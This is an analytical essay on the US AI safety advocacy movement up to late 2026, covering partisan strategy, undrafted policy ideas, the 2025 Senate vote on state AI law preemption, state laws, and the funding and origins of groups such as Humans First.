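*AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (garrison, November 2026) argues that when a policy is popular enough, a partisan who adopts it gains support without harming the policy. In garrison's examples, Trump retreated on tariffs under intense partisan attack because the tariffs were unpopular, and right-wing commentators praised Bernie Sanders for opposing a company's surveillance cameras. If this is right, donors should stop looking for apolitical groups and support groups on both the left and the right.

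The argument assumes that AI regulation is popular and that voters care about it. That was a much better assumption in late 2026 than in 2023, when few voters had a firm opinion, so a funder could reasonably have been cautious then and less so now. Caution can also make a cause more partisan. According to Todd, Good Ventures stopped funding many Republican-leaning think tanks, which left other donors to pay for conservative work on AI. Some have done so, and in July 2026 Public First Action announced a $15 million project to win conservatives over to AI safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

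### Policies that nobody took to Congress

Green-Lowe listed eleven orphaned policies, ideas that nobody had drafted in usable detail or taken to anyone in power.

In 2020, for example, GovAI proposed that AI companies promise in advance to share most of their profits if they invented transformative AI. Its paper suggested payments that rose with profits, like tax brackets. Carrying out the idea would require a lawyer to write a clause for a company's charter and someone to ask a company to adopt it. As far as Green-Lowe knew, nobody had done either five years later.

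Another proposal was to make developers of advanced AI buy insurance, so that insurers would charge reckless companies more. Researchers had made the general case, but anyone drafting a bill would also have to decide how much cover to require, how large a loss the company should bear itself, which harms to exclude, and what happens if one disaster bankrupts the insurer. A co-founder of the Center for AI Policy strongly supported the idea, but the group never settled on a minimum amount of cover.

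The insurance example supports Green-Lowe's complaint about abstract papers, but it weakens his claim that the field already had enough research. Important questions about the proposal were still open, so an advocate could not yet have taken it to Congress. The same is true of his suggestion that chips carry hardware to report their location or what they are computing, because he could find no good estimate of what such features would cost or how long they would take to build. Many orphaned policies needed work from a different kind of researcher, closer to an actuary or an engineer, before they were ready for a lobbyist.

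Green-Lowe recognised this and urged researchers to draft bills themselves. He pointed out that a useful bill can be three pages long and that Congress has its own lawyers to correct the wording. Drafting also raises practical questions that researchers would miss in a literature review. When his group had to decide which department should enforce its rules, it spoke to staff at NIST and learned that the agency did not want the job. The group chose a new office in the Commerce Department, and Romney's bill later proposed the same.

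One reader doubted that the backlog was a problem, arguing that most ideas should drop out at each stage of any pipeline because a few policies are far better than the rest and some that look promising turn out to be harmful. That is a good reason to draft only some of the ideas, but it does not explain why these eleven dropped out, since by Green-Lowe's account nobody had considered and rejected them.

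Some of the ideas later found supporters. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on export-controlled chips, and the Alliance for Secure AI Action later lobbied on it. Green-Lowe later said that he would not call transparency rules for AI companies orphaned, because members of Congress had introduced at least three bills on the subject. Chip tracking obviously appealed to senators worried about China, but a clause on sharing the profits of AI systems that do not yet exist has no similar group of natural supporters.

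### How openly to talk about extinction

The groups disagree about how much to tell officials about catastrophic risk, their deepest worry. Some of the organisations in Green-Lowe's staff count present themselves as ordinary think tanks. Others, such as Americans for Responsible Innovation, discuss catastrophic risk along with child safety, jobs and fraud. The Center for AI Policy said openly that it existed to prevent catastrophes. Its former employee thought that after it closed, no group was promoting strong legislation as a way to prevent them.

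Green-Lowe argued for openness because he thought Congress would not address a danger nobody had explained to it. He was startled by how many aides had never heard that AI might threaten public safety on a large scale. Congress produced two general reports on AI during his time in Washington. By his account, they used the words "existential" and "alignment" (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) only in two footnotes, which dismissed such risks as lacking rigorous evidence.

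But Green-Lowe's group also adjusted its message to its audience, though he disagreed with the quieter groups about how much to hold back. When its lobbyists raised a ban or pause on developing superintelligence, aides gave them blank stares and soon ended the meeting. When they proposed mandatory audits, aides listened respectfully and invited them back, so the group asked for audits. Green-Lowe also advised researchers who wanted government grants for AI safety to talk to officials mostly about reliability and to avoid mentioning superintelligence.

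PauseAI US, which organises protests and local chapters, goes further and asks for a treaty to ban superintelligence until people know how to control it. It has counted over 100 meetings with policymakers, which shows that offices do not simply refuse to see people who ask for a ban, but is weak evidence of influence. Green-Lowe noted that an office will usually give even an unwelcome group a meeting or two with a junior aide, because this is easier than offending it.

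A group that plays down its motives or its donors may look deceptive when a reporter finds them, which was much of David Skaggs's complaint about Horizon. Green-Lowe believed that openness had helped his group with the press, and that journalists had stopped treating AI safety as a billionaires' project partly because of its work. Somebody who read his former colleague's draft thought reporters had investigated the AI companies instead simply because, by 2025, those companies were plainly the most powerful lobby in the field.

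Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* criticises people worried about extinction for raising the alarm before they had built a broad coalition that could turn public anger into political action. On this view, the choice of words matters less than who belongs to the coalition, and the largest congressional vote on AI in 2025 gives that view some support.

### The Senate vote on state laws

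In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their own AI laws for ten years. Senator Cruz then wrote a Senate version that pressured states by tying the ban to federal broadband money. Large technology companies and investors wanted Congress to act to avoid following 50 different sets of rules. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting to keep it.

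Two groups with longtermist donors, Americans for Responsible Innovation and Encode, campaigned against the ban, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic opposed it in the *New York Times*. But their allies outside the network were far more powerful. Forty state attorneys general from both parties signed a letter of protest, and 17 Republican governors signed another. Child-safety groups, unions and musicians objected, and Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, attacked the ban from the right.

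The decisive figure was Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee. Her state had passed a law in 2024 to stop AI from imitating musicians' voices without permission. Two days before the vote, she agreed with Cruz on a five-year ban with exceptions for child safety and for artists. Her allies objected that the exceptions were too weak, and the next day she abandoned the deal and proposed removing the ban. Once the ban was certain to lose, Cruz and almost everyone else voted with her. The 99 to 1 vote makes the contest look more one-sided than it was, since a shorter ban had seemed likely to pass that same weekend.

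Research on catastrophic risk appears to have mattered little to the vote. Opponents of the ban talked mainly about children, artists and the right of states to make their own laws, and none of these arguments relied on a paper from CSET or RAND. The usual accounts of the vote don't mention placed staff either. The Senate Commerce Committee had hired a Horizon fellow some years earlier, but its chairman still wrote the Senate's version of the ban, and the members made the decision whichever party the fellow worked for.

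The advocates' contribution is harder to judge. They were in Washington, followed the bill closely and could supply arguments to a wavering senator. But the Center for AI Policy had just laid off most of its staff, and its absence made no visible difference. The vote is also better evidence of how to stop a bill than of how to pass one. Many of the same groups supported the GAIN AI Act that year, without governors, musicians or child-safety groups leading the campaign, and Congress dropped it.

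States kept passing AI laws. California enacted SB 53 in September 2025, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December after negotiating changes. Both laws cover developers of the most advanced systems. The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that concentrates on state legislatures, had worked on both. Supporters of a federal override tried to add one to the annual defence bill late that year, but negotiators left it out. Days later Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatening to withhold broadband money from some states. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so companies still needed Congress or a court to block those laws.

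The dispute also divided Republicans. Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, proposed an AI Bill of Rights for his state, and Spitfire News reported that the group Humans First brought Trump supporters to the state capitol to back it. The bill passed the state senate and then stalled. In the 2026 elections, Leading the Future supported candidates who wanted a single federal law, with poor results. Congress does not seem to have passed a general override before the November vote, and from January 2027 supporters of an override will need to win over a Democratic majority. They could still get an override by offering federal safety rules in return, which would test whether the coalition of 2025, united by opposition, can agree on what it wants.

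### Grassroots groups and the origins of Humans First

At the end of November 2026, grassroots groups were still complaining of a shortage of money. Gates (2026) wrote in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that both charities and 501(c)(4)s doing this work had been "very underfunded" compared with the rest of the AI safety field. Gates added that a group that is always short of money becomes too timid to act on opportunities, and that donations would be useful within weeks.

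Gates has a stake in the argument because he founded Humans in Control, though Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org, took over as its director in August. The groups wrote most of their own descriptions in the post, and nobody checked them independently. Other accounts agree, but they come from people who also have a stake in the argument. PauseAI's international organisation called movement building "badly neglected" in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, and one reader asked how it had explained to its volunteers that it had only about six months of money left.

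The sums are small enough to make the complaint believable. PauseAI US, a separate group, had three staff and a projected budget of $440,000 for 2026. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). It raised $20 million of that in ten days, about 45 times PauseAI US's projected budget for the year.

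By 2026, donors were willing to fund politics but preferred elections to organising. An election has a fixed date and a clear result, and a committee can turn a large donation into advertisements within days. Local chapters take years to build, and volunteers may leave. Humans in Control said in its appeal that people had been willing to take part, but that it was too early to know whether they would stay and lead teams without close help from staff.

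Humans First shows how hard it can be to organise across party lines, and how long a group can remain associated with a donor. The Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026) reports that the group grew out of a project at the Center for AI Safety and that its early funding came from Open Philanthropy. It began as a nonpartisan movement. In March 2026 an associate of Bannon joined a former organiser from the Sunrise Movement, a left-wing climate group, at a meeting in a New York church hall. A month later Humans First announced that it was now an organisation of "grassroots conservatives".

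Its new leader was Amy Kremer, a Tea Party activist who had helped organise the rally in Washington before the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* reports that Humans First had recruited her earlier in 2026 to help it reach conservatives, and that she became its chair in April. She told the Washington Examiner that the joint effort was a great idea in theory, but that left and right used different language and worked in completely different ways. In May more than 60 Trump supporters, including Bannon, signed the group's letter asking Trump to have the government examine and approve the most powerful AI models before their release. The proposal was close to what the Center for AI Policy had wanted, but think-tank staff with a background in philosophy would have had trouble recruiting these signatories.

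Some of Trump's other allies called Humans First a front for effective altruists. Its origins give them a reason to ask whether it is, but the evidence does not show that a donor arranged the group's conservative turn or chose Kremer. Kremer said that Moskovitz had not given to the Center for AI Safety for several years, that Humans First had become independent before she joined, and that Humans First had taken no money from him. She added that she was "out there raising money right now".
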